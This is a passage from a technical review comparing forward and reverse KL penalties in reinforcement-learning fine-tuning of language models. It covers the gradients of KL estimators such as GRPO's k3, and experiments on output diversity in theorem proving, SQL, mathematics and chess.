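One can compute a text's probability under such a target up to the normalising constant, but sampling from the target is difficult. Khalifa and colleagues therefore sampled from the policy and weighted each sample by target(y)/π(y). With these weights, the average gradient equals the gradient of the forward KL from the target. If the policy produces a text too rarely, that text gets a large weight when it appears.

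Go and colleagues extended the method to any f-divergence. Their theorem gives the gradient as

average over the policy's outputs of f′( π(y)/target(y) ) · (gradient of log π(y))

This is the ordinary policy gradient with −f′ in place of the reward. The table shows this substitute reward for two outputs, shifted to be zero when the policy and the target agree.

| Divergence | Output the target never produces | Output the target produces 1,000 times as often as the policy |
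|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1 | 999 |
| α = 0.5 | −2 | 61 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.7 | 6.2 |
| Reverse KL | minus infinity | 6.9 |

Forward KL strongly pushes the model to recover outputs it has lost, but a single rare sample can dominate a batch. Jensen-Shannon divergence gives no sample a huge or infinite weight, which helps explain why training with it is steady.

Go and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and total variation, whose substitute reward is always plus or minus 0.5. Their thirteen tasks included using required words, balancing gender, summarising accurately and writing code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task. Jensen-Shannon often did much better than forward KL, sometimes even when success was measured by forward KL. No method could beat a perfect minimiser of forward KL on that measure, so noise or difficulty in training must have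 outweighed the theoretical advantage of minimising it directly. The differences persisted across models from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

### The argument from binary rewards

When a checker scores each answer 1 or 0, a natural target is the reference restricted to correct answers (the "filtered reference"). Among all policies that give only correct answers, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

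Dymetman points out that training can't minimise reverse KL from this target, the filtered reference. The target gives wrong answers no probability, while a standard language model gives every token some probability and so can always err. Reverse KL is therefore infinite for every such model, however rarely it errs, and can't be used to compare them. Forward KL averages only over correct answers, so it stays finite as long as the policy gives each of them some probability.

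A reverse-KL penalty avoids this problem because its optimum is the exponential target, which leaves wrong answers a small probability and approaches the filtered reference as β shrinks. If the reference is right 22% of the time and β is 0.1, the forward KL from the filtered reference to the exponential target is only 0.0002 nats, though the reverse KL is still infinite.

Lowering β gives errors more weight in the objective and variety less. Dymetman illustrates this with a reference that gives five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, where only the first three are correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. Once β falls below about 0.064, this collapsed policy scores higher on the penalised objective. The varied policy,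 however, has a much lower forward KL from the filtered reference, at 0.07 nats against 0.91.

The infinite value alone does not show that a reverse-KL penalty causes collapse. Developers who use the penalty never train on the infinite objective, and a policy that could match the exponential target would keep the reference's variety. The argument also holds only if the policy can't match the target or training doesn't find it. Dymetman therefore calls collapse at small β a qualitative prediction rather than a formal guarantee. In his toy model, even a policy that could match the target collapsed when training used a small β from the start. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so a better schedule for β may provide part of the benefit of a different divergence.

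### Alpha divergences in theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues, who include Dymetman, train towards the filtered reference with alpha divergences. For α below 1, these stay finite when the policy makes mistakes, and they split into two parts. If c is the share of correct answers, then

divergence = (1 − c^α) / (α(1 − α)) + c^α · (divergence among correct answers only)

The first part penalises errors, and the second penalises an uneven spread over correct answers. In the paper's example, two correct answers have equal target probabilities, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and errs 10% of the time. With α at 0.5, errors account for 0.21 of the total of 0.58. With α at 0.99, they account for 10.0 of 10.3, so the uneven spread contributes very little to the objective.

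In training, each sampled answer gets the substitute reward

( target(y) / π(y) )^(1−α) − 1

A wrong answer always gets −1. If the policy produces a correct answer one-ninth as often as the target does, that answer gets 8 when α is 0, 2 when α is 0.5, and 0.25 when α is 0.9. As α approaches 1, every correct answer gets about 0, one more than a wrong answer, so the method becomes ordinary reward maximisation with no KL penalty.

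Kruszewski and colleagues tested the α-DPG method in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with seven billion parameters, on about 10,000 problems, then generated 256 proof attempts for each of 200 unseen problems. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt among the 256. The last column measures the variety of tactics, the commands that make up a proof.

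| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 2.62 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.7% | 86.0% | 2.04 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 |

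Raising α makes a single attempt at a proof more likely to succeed but makes the proofs less varied. The policy trained with α = 0.25 solved 15 more problems in 256 attempts than GRPO without a penalty, but its single attempts succeeded less often. For one problem, GRPO without a penalty produced the same proof in all sixteen attempts.

The advantage over a reverse-KL penalty is much smaller. GRPO with β = 0.1 solved only three fewer problems than α = 0.25, and its pass@1 was 1.4 points lower. The experiment included no GRPO run with β between 0 and 0.1, so it doesn't show whether a weaker reverse-KL penalty would offer the same trade-offs as the intermediate divergences.

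The results for the most attractive compromise in the table may also be partly due to luck. With α at 0.96, the policy nearly matched unpenalised GRPO on single attempts and solved ten more problems. But the neighbouring values of 0.95 and 0.97 gave a pass@256 of 84.5% and 81.5%, so results near that point vary by several problems. Variety in proof tactics is also quite different from variety in human language.

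Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence rather than the target. The divergence could reduce diversity through the course training takes or through the compromise it favours at the end. To find out which, they suggest raising α gradually during training and checking whether the early diversity survives, but they leave that test for later work.

### The cost of tuning

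An intermediate divergence gives developers another way to trade reliability against variety. In the alpha family, the effect of changing α is uneven. In the Lean experiment, pass@1 rose by 3 points between α = 0 and α = 0.75, and by another 7 between 0.75 and 0.999. Nine of the thirteen values that Kruszewski and colleagues tried were 0.9 or higher. If developers use a penalty towards the reference, they must also choose its β.

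How a penalty is applied can matter too. Wang and colleagues found PPO unstable when they subtracted a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty from the reward, because these penalties fluctuated much more than reverse KL. PPO worked better when they kept the penalty as a separate term in the loss.

Training towards the filtered reference requires estimating how often the reference is right on each problem, because that rate normalises the target. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated it from the four answers they had already sampled for the problem, with a lower limit of one in 10,000. Using 128 samples from the reference instead did not clearly improve results.

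They also had to cap the substitute reward at 10, because training with α at 0.5 or below was unstable without a cap. With α at 0, a correct answer that the policy produces a thousand times too rarely should get a reward of 999 but gets 10. The run labelled forward KL therefore rewarded nearly lost answers much less than true forward KL would have.

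## Whether training code applies the direction it names

The cap that Kruszewski and colleagues used weakened forward KL without changing its direction. Some widely used training code, however, updates the model with the gradient of forward KL, although its developers describe the penalty as reverse KL. The mismatch comes from how the code estimates KL from samples.

### Three ways to estimate KL

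Because nobody can sum over every possible text, programs estimate reverse KL, most simply by averaging log(π/reference) over the policy's samples, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but very noisy, and that it can even come out negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described two alternatives. With r for the reference's probability of a sampled text divided by the policy's, the three estimates are

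- k1 = −log r
- k2 = (log r)² / 2
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the simple method. k2 is never negative and is nearly right when the policy is close to the reference, but its average is generally wrong. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over the policy's outputs, r averages exactly 1, because Σ π(y) · reference(y)/π(y) = Σ reference(y) = 1, so the added term cancels out on average. k3 is never negative either, and it usually varies less than k1.

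The table applies the three estimates to the collapsed policy from the film example.

| Sampled reply | Probability under the policy | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was good" | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| "I enjoyed it" | 0.01 | 39 | −3.66 | 6.71 | 34.34 |
| "Good it film" | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the policy's replies | | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

k1 and k3 both average to the true reverse KL of 0.44 nats. The 34.34 for "I enjoyed it" means that k3 can also be much noisier than k1, if the policy has nearly dropped something that the reference often says.

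### The gradient of each estimate

To reduce the KL, a program needs the KL's gradient as well as its value. Changing the parameters changes the average of an estimate in two ways, by changing the estimate for each text and by changing how often the policy produces each text. If a developer puts the estimate in the loss, automatic differentiation (the standard way of computing gradients from code) captures only the first change, because it treats the sampled texts as fixed. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out how this omission affects each estimate.

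Write s(y) for the gradient of log π(y). Its average over the policy's outputs is zero, because probabilities always add up to one:

Σ π(y) · s(y) = gradient of Σ π(y) = gradient of 1 = 0

With both changes included, and with every average taken over the policy's outputs, the true gradients are

- reverse KL: average of −log r · s
- forward KL: average of −r · s

The forward formula holds because only log π(y) depends on the parameters, which gives −Σ reference(y) · s(y), and reference(y) equals r · π(y).

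The gradient of log r is −s and the gradient of r is −r · s, so the three estimates in the loss give

- k1: s, which averages to zero
- k2: −log r · s, which averages to the gradient of reverse KL
- k3: (1 − r) · s, which averages to the gradient of forward KL.

An estimate with the right average value can therefore have the wrong gradient. In the film example, with a free parameter for each reply, the average step for "I enjoyed it" is 0 with k1, 0.04 with k2 and 0.38 with k3. The k2 and k3 steps match those calculated earlier for reverse and forward KL, respectively.

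Tang and Munos stress that k3 restrains the policy by accident. It includes the added term r − 1 only to reduce noise, but all of the restraint comes from that term. Multiplying the term by any number λ keeps the average value correct but makes the gradient λ times that of forward KL.

### Estimates in the reward

Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β · k1 from the reward instead. Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number and multiplies it by s, so the penalty contributes the average of k1 · s, which is the reverse-KL gradient. InstructGPT's penalty has the same form, so it applies the KL direction that the paper describes.

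k3 does not work in the reward. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that its gradient there is the gradient of reverse KL minus that of forward KL. Training then pushes forward KL up. With β at 0.1, the collapsed film policy would lose 3.4 points of reward each time it produced "I enjoyed it", a reply it already gives far too rarely. With k1 it would gain 0.37.

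### GRPO and the wrong label

GRPO's published recipe puts k3, an estimator of reverse KL, in the loss. In a test with 100 possible outputs, Tang and Munos found that training this way approached the optimum of the forward-KL penalty rather than the exponential target of the reverse-KL penalty. They also found the same design in later papers and list the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct among the code that may be affected. When a paper reports using standard GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, the penalty applied in training may therefore have been closer to forward KL.

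This could change the interpretation of earlier comparisons. For example, if Kruszewski and colleagues used the standard loss for their GRPO run with β at 0.1, its penalty was mostly forward KL, which might help explain why the run's results were so close to those for α = 0.25.

The error is easy to fix. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) multiply k3 by the policy's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio equals 1, so the value of k3 doesn't change, but differentiating the ratio restores the missing part of the gradient. They note that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a similar version of k3, so the label "reverse KL" is correct for at least one recent model trained with GRPO.

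### Why k3 in the loss is not a supervised anchor

k3 in the loss and a supervised anchor both follow forward KL, but they learn from different texts. The supervised anchor uses human text, whereas k3 reweights the policy's own samples. In the film example, the average step of 0.38 for "I enjoyed it" comes almost entirely from the one reply in a hundred that contains it, which produces a step of 37.6. A sample of "It was good" produces a step of only 0.004. In batches without that reply, k3 does almost nothing to restore it, as with any penalty computed on the policy's own samples.

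Programs also usually apply k3 one token at a time, so the loss approximates forward KL for the next token, but only after text that the policy wrote itself. If the policy never starts a reply with "I", the loss doesn't train the words that could follow it. Tang and Munos conclude that this loss does not match the gradient of any KL divergence between whole texts.

A token-by-token loss in either direction also leaves out each token's effect on later ones. The reverse-KL gradient for whole texts multiplies s, the gradient of each token's log-probability, by the sum of log(π/reference) over that token and all later ones. If an ordinary opening word tends to lead the policy into gibberish, a whole-text penalty therefore makes that word less likely too, while a token-by-token loss acts only on the gibberish. k1 in the reward includes the later tokens, so replacing k3 in the loss with k1 in the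 reward adds these later effects as well as changing the direction.

### Training experiments

Tang and Munos compared the gradients on Llama 3.1 models. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems with β at 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct reverse-KL gradient gave similar rewards at the same distance from the reference. They suspect that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions to agree. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, the correct gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, while k3 made little progress. They measured success by reverse KL, so this result confirms that k3 doesn't minimise reverse KL, but it doesn't show that k3 produces a worse model.

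Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. They tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, but left out k2.

| Estimate and place | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable, highest accuracy |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
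| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable, lower accuracy |

In theory, k1 in the loss should have the same effect as no penalty. Shah and colleagues suspect that the noise it adds caused the instability.

With β at 0.05, Qwen was more accurate with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. The relative gains were 6% on two mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. In a further test on Qwen, putting k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the reverse-KL gradient, also gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss alone.

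These results don't show that reverse KL is the better direction, because the versions with the correct gradient also count the effect on later tokens. The same β is also a stricter penalty under forward KL than under reverse KL when rewards are 0 or 1, and accuracy fell as β rose in both stable setups, so a smaller β for k3 might have narrowed the gap.

Shah and colleagues also found that Qwen's forward KL from the reference stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and that its entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. This pattern is expected from the gradients, but Shah and colleagues say it doesn't explain the difference in accuracy.

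Zhang and Ba compared the two directions more directly. A language model computes a probability for every next token, so a program can calculate KL exactly over the k most likely tokens and estimate the rest from one extra sample. For forward KL, these are the reference's most likely tokens, so the penalty can raise the probability of a token the policy no longer samples, provided the policy still writes the text before it. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions using a search engine, with k set to 32. Their reference was a moving average of the policy's weights, so it changed as the policy did.

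| Penalty | Average score on seven question sets |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO (k3, fixed reference) | 31.2% |
| k3, moving reference | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |
| Top-k reverse KL with a spreading term | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL with a spreading term | 42.4% |

Forward KL beat reverse KL by about six points and kept entropy higher for most of training. The gap disappeared after adding a spreading term, which moves probability from the most likely tokens to the others, much as an entropy bonus would. The benefit of forward KL in this task therefore probably came from keeping the policy's choices spread out, which developers can do in other ways.

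Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with penalties that included later tokens, and gave each model sixteen attempts per problem. With k3 as the estimate in both directions, reverse KL solved more problems on five of six tests, including 85% against 76% on MATH500. Forward KL did better on the sixth, the 2025 AIME competition, with 19% against 12%. They suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

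Shah and colleagues also found that a KL penalty in the reward made GRPO training collapse on all three models they tried. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, only the penalties differ, and the division enlarges even tiny differences to the size of ordinary reward differences, whatever the penalty's coefficient β is. They avoided this in their main experiments by using RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues instead add the penalty after GRPO has rescaled the rewards.

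### What to check in a comparison

Before trusting a comparison labelled forward against reverse, a reader should check several details, preferably in the code:

- The order of the distributions in the formula. Tang and Munos use "reverse" for KL(reference || policy), which most papers call forward.
- The estimate and its place. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three common libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. A paper may print the formula for reverse KL while its configuration file selects k3 in the loss.
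- The source of the samples. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 estimates neither KL direction if the tokens come from anything other than the policy being scored. Training on old samples needs a correction for this.
- The treatment of later tokens, which should be the same in both runs.
- The strength of each penalty. A fair comparison tries several values of β for each direction and compares runs that reach the same reward.
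- The distance from the reference. Similar results from two policies that stayed close to it say little about what happens in longer training.

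## Evidence on diversity

Researchers usually compare the two KL directions by how varied the trained policy's outputs are. There are several measures of variety, and a policy can look varied by one and collapsed by another.

### What the measures count

Entropy is the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own outputs. Tracking it during training takes little compute, but it does not measure quality. In the film example, the reference has an entropy of 0.72 nats and the collapsed policy has 0.11. The policy that produces the garbled reply 30% of the time has 1.09, so by entropy alone it is more varied than the human speakers the reference represents. Entropy also counts two wordings of the same remark as different outputs.

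Scores based on distinct n-grams, such as distinct-2 in the f-DPO experiments, measure variety of wording. Long texts score lower because common phrases recur, so some researchers divide the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected in a text of that length, rather than by the total. Neither version detects an idea repeated in different words, such as the same opinion expressed as "I loved it", "A wonderful film" and "Superb acting".

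Semantic spread is scored as the average distance between the outputs' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a second model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Rewording a text hardly changes its embedding, so the score can't show whether a policy has lost idioms or ways of speaking. "It was good" and "It was bad" may also get similar embeddings because they share a topic. A natural language inference (NLI) model can detect that difference because it classifies whether one sentence contradicts another.

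Pass@k is the usual measure when a program can check the answers. If a model generates n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@8 is 77%. The measure distinguishes a model that solves every problem half the time from one that always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@8 is 99.6% and 50%. It doesn't show how many different solutions a model knows, because a single correct answer is enough and the other correct answers could be copies of it.

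### An early result on the KL coefficient

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measured diversity using length-adjusted distinct n-grams, embedding distance and a natural language inference (NLI) score, as listed in Kirk and Mediratta's conference slides. They applied these measures to several answers to the same input and to answers to different inputs.

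Reinforcement learning produced less diverse outputs than fine-tuning but generalised better to new kinds of input. In the slides' examples, the fine-tuned model's replies begin with phrases such as "Could you help", "I'm thinking" and "So what is", while those of the model trained with reinforcement learning begin with "Please help with", "Please help me" and "Please assist me". Low diversity across inputs is a warning sign, particularly for language, because it means that the policy writes in much the same way whatever the input.

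Kirk and colleagues also varied beta, the coefficient of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty lowered performance but did not restore the diversity of answers to the same input. A large enough penalty must eventually return the policy to the reference model and restore its diversity, so the finding applies only to the strengths they tried. Still, it suggests that raising beta may not be enough to recover diversity in practice. They had no forward-KL runs for comparison, so the finding doesn't show whether the direction of the KL penalty affects diversity.

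### Rehearsing questions the model can already answer

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares forward and reverse KL in Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), which uses the divergence to make the policy rehearse what the initial model could already do.

Before training, the initial model answers every question eight times. Questions with at least six correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or seven for Qwen models, go into a "near-perfect" set, and most of the others go into an exploration set. The model then answers each near-perfect question once more. The question stays in the set only if the new answer is correct, and the program stores that answer.

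Training then treats the two sets differently. On exploration questions, the policy learns from the reward with no KL penalty at all. On near-perfect questions, it gets no reward, only a rehearsal loss on the stored answers:

total loss = reward loss on exploration questions + η · divergence on near-perfect questions

The coefficient η (eta) plays the role of beta. In the forward-KL version, DPH-F, the divergence equals the average of −log π(stored answer) plus a constant, so it is an ordinary supervised loss on text written by the initial model rather than by humans. Each step uses eight times as many new answers (2,048) as stored ones (256), whereas InstructGPT used eight pretraining examples for every new answer. No reference model has to run during training, which saves computation.

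A second version, DPH-JS, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence on the same stored answers. Its loss is lowest when the policy gives a stored answer the same probability as the initial model did. The likelihood loss in DPH-F keeps falling as the answer's probability rises past that value. If there were many stored answers to the same question, raising the probability of one would limit the others, and these effects would balance out. With only one, training on this loss favours that answer over all the others the initial model might have given, so any variety it preserves has to come from the range of questions.

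For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The training questions came from the Bird dataset, with 6,710 in the exploration set and 2,248 in the near-perfect set. They tested the result on Bird, on Spider, a second SQL dataset with different databases, and on six sets of mathematics problems. The mathematics column averages the six, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem depending on the set.

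| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL (DPH-F) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
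| Jensen-Shannon (DPH-JS) | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

On Bird, the dataset used for training, the forward-KL and reverse-KL policies tied at pass@16, and both scored below the initial model. The forward-KL policy did better on questions unlike those in training. On Spider, it lost 7.5 points of pass@16, while the reverse-KL policy lost 12.6. In mathematics, the forward-KL policy stayed about as good as before, but the reverse-KL policy lost 11.9 points. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the forward-KL policy solved 14 and the reverse-KL policy solved 7.

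On Spider, the reverse-KL policy seems to have lost variety rather than skill. Its single best answer was right as often as the initial model's, at 71.0%, but fifteen more attempts helped it much less than they helped the initial model. The table has no single-answer scores for mathematics, so it can't be used to distinguish the two explanations there.

Li and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and averaged pass@k over seven tests. Forward KL scored higher than reverse KL on both Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Llama fell from 55.06 before training to 49.64 with reverse KL and 54.44 with forward KL, while Qwen rose from 65.39 to 68.01 and 70.39 respectively. A 32-billion-parameter model already specialised in SQL lost only 1.2 points of pass@16 on Spider when trained using GRPO without a penalty, compared with 12.6 for the smaller Llama. That experiment had no reverse-KL run, but it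 suggests that the loss may be smaller when the model is larger or better prepared.

In a smaller test of answer style, Li and colleagues built an initial model that solved SQL problems in five styles, trained it further with either reverse or forward KL, and sampled 32 answers to each question. After training with reverse KL, the model gave most answers in a single style, whereas with forward KL it still used several.

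The reverse-KL objective doesn't explain that collapse. At its optimum with a small coefficient, each style's share of the answers would be its original share multiplied by its success rate, then rescaled. Five styles with success rates between 55% and 60% would therefore keep almost the same shares. Something else in training, such as the tendency for common outputs to gain probability fastest, must have removed the other styles.

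### Other differences between the runs

In this comparison, the reverse-KL penalty applied to every question and to all of the policy's own answers, right or wrong. On hard questions, it therefore held the policy close to an initial model that usually failed. The forward-KL loss applied only to correct answers on questions that the initial model already answered almost perfectly. A cleaner test of KL direction would restrict the reverse-KL penalty to those questions too.

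The choice of questions also had a large effect in Li and colleagues' experiments. When they trained the Jensen-Shannon version with every question in both sets, rehearsing more questions preserved more variety but left the policy worse at the task. Pass@16 on Spider rose from 84.1 to 90.3, a larger change than the 5.1-point difference between forward and reverse KL. On Bird, pass@16 rose from 72.4 to 76.6, above the initial model, but the share of correct single answers fell from 62.8% to 57.4%.

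The runs with alpha divergences give a better indication of the effect of direction, because they used the same split of questions and the same coefficient as the forward-KL run. With α = 0 as forward KL and α = 1 as reverse KL (Li and colleagues number them the other way round), the results were:

| Rehearsal loss | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
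| α = 0.2 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.82 |
| α = 0.5 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.62 |
| α = 0.8 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.90 |

On both SQL datasets, pass@16 falls steadily as the loss moves towards reverse KL. In mathematics, the run with α = 0.8 scored 57.90, more than nine points above the ordinary reverse-KL run. This closed about three quarters of the gap between reverse and forward KL, although the divergence was still far from forward KL. Rehearsal on stored correct answers, or the removal of the penalty from hard questions, probably accounts for most of the gap.

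The penalties also differ in strength, with η at 0.01 for forward and reverse KL and 0.2 for Jensen-Shannon. When the policy is close to the initial model, Li and colleagues' version of Jensen-Shannon is a quarter as steep as KL, so 0.2 corresponds to a KL coefficient of about 0.05. The Jensen-Shannon run with η at 0.05 is a fairer match for forward KL. It scored 70.9 on Bird and 83.8 on Spider, slightly below forward KL on both, so Jensen-Shannon's apparent lead on Bird may only reflect a stronger penalty.

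Equal coefficients do not make the forward and reverse penalties equally strong, since the two losses apply to different texts. Li and colleagues kept the reverse-KL coefficient low because, above 0.02, the policy did no better than DAPO on Bird, the task it was trained on. This is reasonable when tuning for Bird, but a larger coefficient might have preserved more of the model's ability on Spider and in mathematics.

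The reverse-KL penalty may also have been mislabelled in the code. The appendix describes that run as consistent with "the standard GRPO implementation" but doesn't name the estimator. If the run used the k3 estimator in the loss, both penalties pushed the model in the direction of forward KL, and the results differed because the penalties covered different questions and answers from different sources.

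Li and colleagues write in the abstract of the version published in 2026 that reverse KL speeds up the loss of old skills. The right comparison is with DAPO, which uses the same training settings as the reverse-KL run but has no penalty. Adding reverse KL raised pass@16 from 69.0 to 71.8 on Bird and from 76.7 to 80.6 on Spider, but lowered the mathematics average from 52.63 to 48.45. The claim therefore holds for mathematics but not for SQL. Each SQL result comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by its pass@16 on Bird, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

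### Mixed results in mathematics

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that forward KL helps a policy discover solutions that the initial model could not find. Its reason is that the optimum under reverse KL gives zero probability to any output to which the reference gives zero, while forward KL does not penalize such outputs. Language models never give an output exactly zero probability, so the argument can apply only to extremely rare outputs, and reverse KL with a small coefficient also allows these to become common if they are rewarded. Under either direction, the policy must produce such an output by chance before the reward can reinforce it.

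Deng and colleagues' method, RAPO, combines a forward-KL penalty with an entropy bonus. It also flattens the reference distribution where rewards are low, so that the penalty encourages exploration there. A simpler version, RAPO-light, leaves the reference unchanged, so it gives a clearer comparison with reverse KL. They trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on about 8,000 problems and measured pass@1024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams.

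| Training | 3B, 2024 | 3B, 2025 | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| RAPO-light | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| RAPO | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

RAPO-light scored higher than reverse KL in three of the four columns, once by only half a point, and 5.6 points lower in the fourth. Each test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The largest gain, on the 2025 test with the bigger model, is about four problems.

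Lucky guesses are a serious problem with this measure because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses per problem, one would get 64% of the problems right on average, which is about the score of the smaller initial model. A policy can therefore raise its pass@1024 by spreading its final answers over more numbers, without finding any new line of reasoning.

The entropy bonus in RAPO-light also spreads the policy's choices, so the gains may not come from forward KL. When Zhang and Ba trained with forward and reverse KL and added a term with a similar effect in both cases, the advantage of forward KL disappeared.

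RAPO's estimate of forward KL also has a gradient problem. With u for the reference's probability divided by the policy's, the estimate is u · log u − u + 1, which averages to forward KL over the policy's samples. If the training code differentiates this estimate directly in the loss, the gradient is −u · log u · s instead of the correct −u · s, where s is again the gradient of log π. For the lost film reply, where u is 39, the pull back toward the reference would be about 3.7 times as strong as under true forward KL. Using equal coefficients in a comparison would therefore not make the penalties equally strong.

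By contrast, reverse KL did better on five of six mathematics tests in an ablation on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by Yao and colleagues, who call their method FRPO. They report pass@16 scores for all six tests.

| Training | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 36.2% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.5% |
| FRPO, forward KL | 47.8% |
| FRPO, reverse KL | 52.4% |
| FRPO, forward KL, with a baseline | 46.4% |
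| FRPO, reverse KL, with a baseline | 47.9% |

Forward KL did worse than no penalty. Yao and colleagues suggest that it kept entropy too high, which is plausible because a long solution can fail at any step. Suppose a solution involves 100 choices, and the policy gets each one right 99% of the time. At least one of sixteen attempts will almost certainly be correct. If more randomness lowers the accuracy of each choice to 95%, the chance of that falls to 9%. But Yao and colleagues did not vary entropy separately from the direction of the KL, so their explanation remains a guess.

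The last two rows show that the ranking is fragile. k3 is never negative, so the penalty for later tokens always pushes in the same direction. To correct this, Yao and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the average KL per token multiplied by the number of tokens still to come. With this baseline, reverse KL's MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 68.3%, and its average lead over forward KL shrank from 4.6 points to 1.5. A baseline is supposed to reduce noise without changing the average gradient, but this one depends on the answer's length, which the policy affects, so it may also have changed the objective.

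It is also unclear which formula the forward-KL runs used to estimate the divergence. The main text gives one for samples from the policy, and the appendix gives another that is correct only for samples from the reference. Applied to the policy's samples, the appendix formula would average to the chi-squared divergence minus reverse KL, which penalises a policy much more for adding outputs that are unlikely under the reference than for dropping likely ones. A run with that penalty would provide little evidence about forward KL.

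Yao and colleagues' main results on larger models leave the effect of KL direction unclear. They compared FRPO, which uses reverse KL, with GRPO plus a penalty in the loss. If that penalty was the usual k3, its gradient was that of forward KL at each token. On the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO with the loss penalty scored higher on four of six tests, including the 2025 AIME, by 51% to 42%. On the 30-billion-parameter model, FRPO scored higher on all six, with 45% to 22% on the same competition. The two methods differ in how they treat later tokens as well as in KL direction, and their ranking reverses between two models of the same family.

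### A comparison in chess

Chess avoids several of these difficulties because a program can list every legal move and compute KL exactly in either direction. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, started from a network that picks a move without searching ahead. They trained it further through self-play and compared forward and reverse KL penalties for leaving its original distribution over moves with an ordinary entropy bonus and with no penalty.

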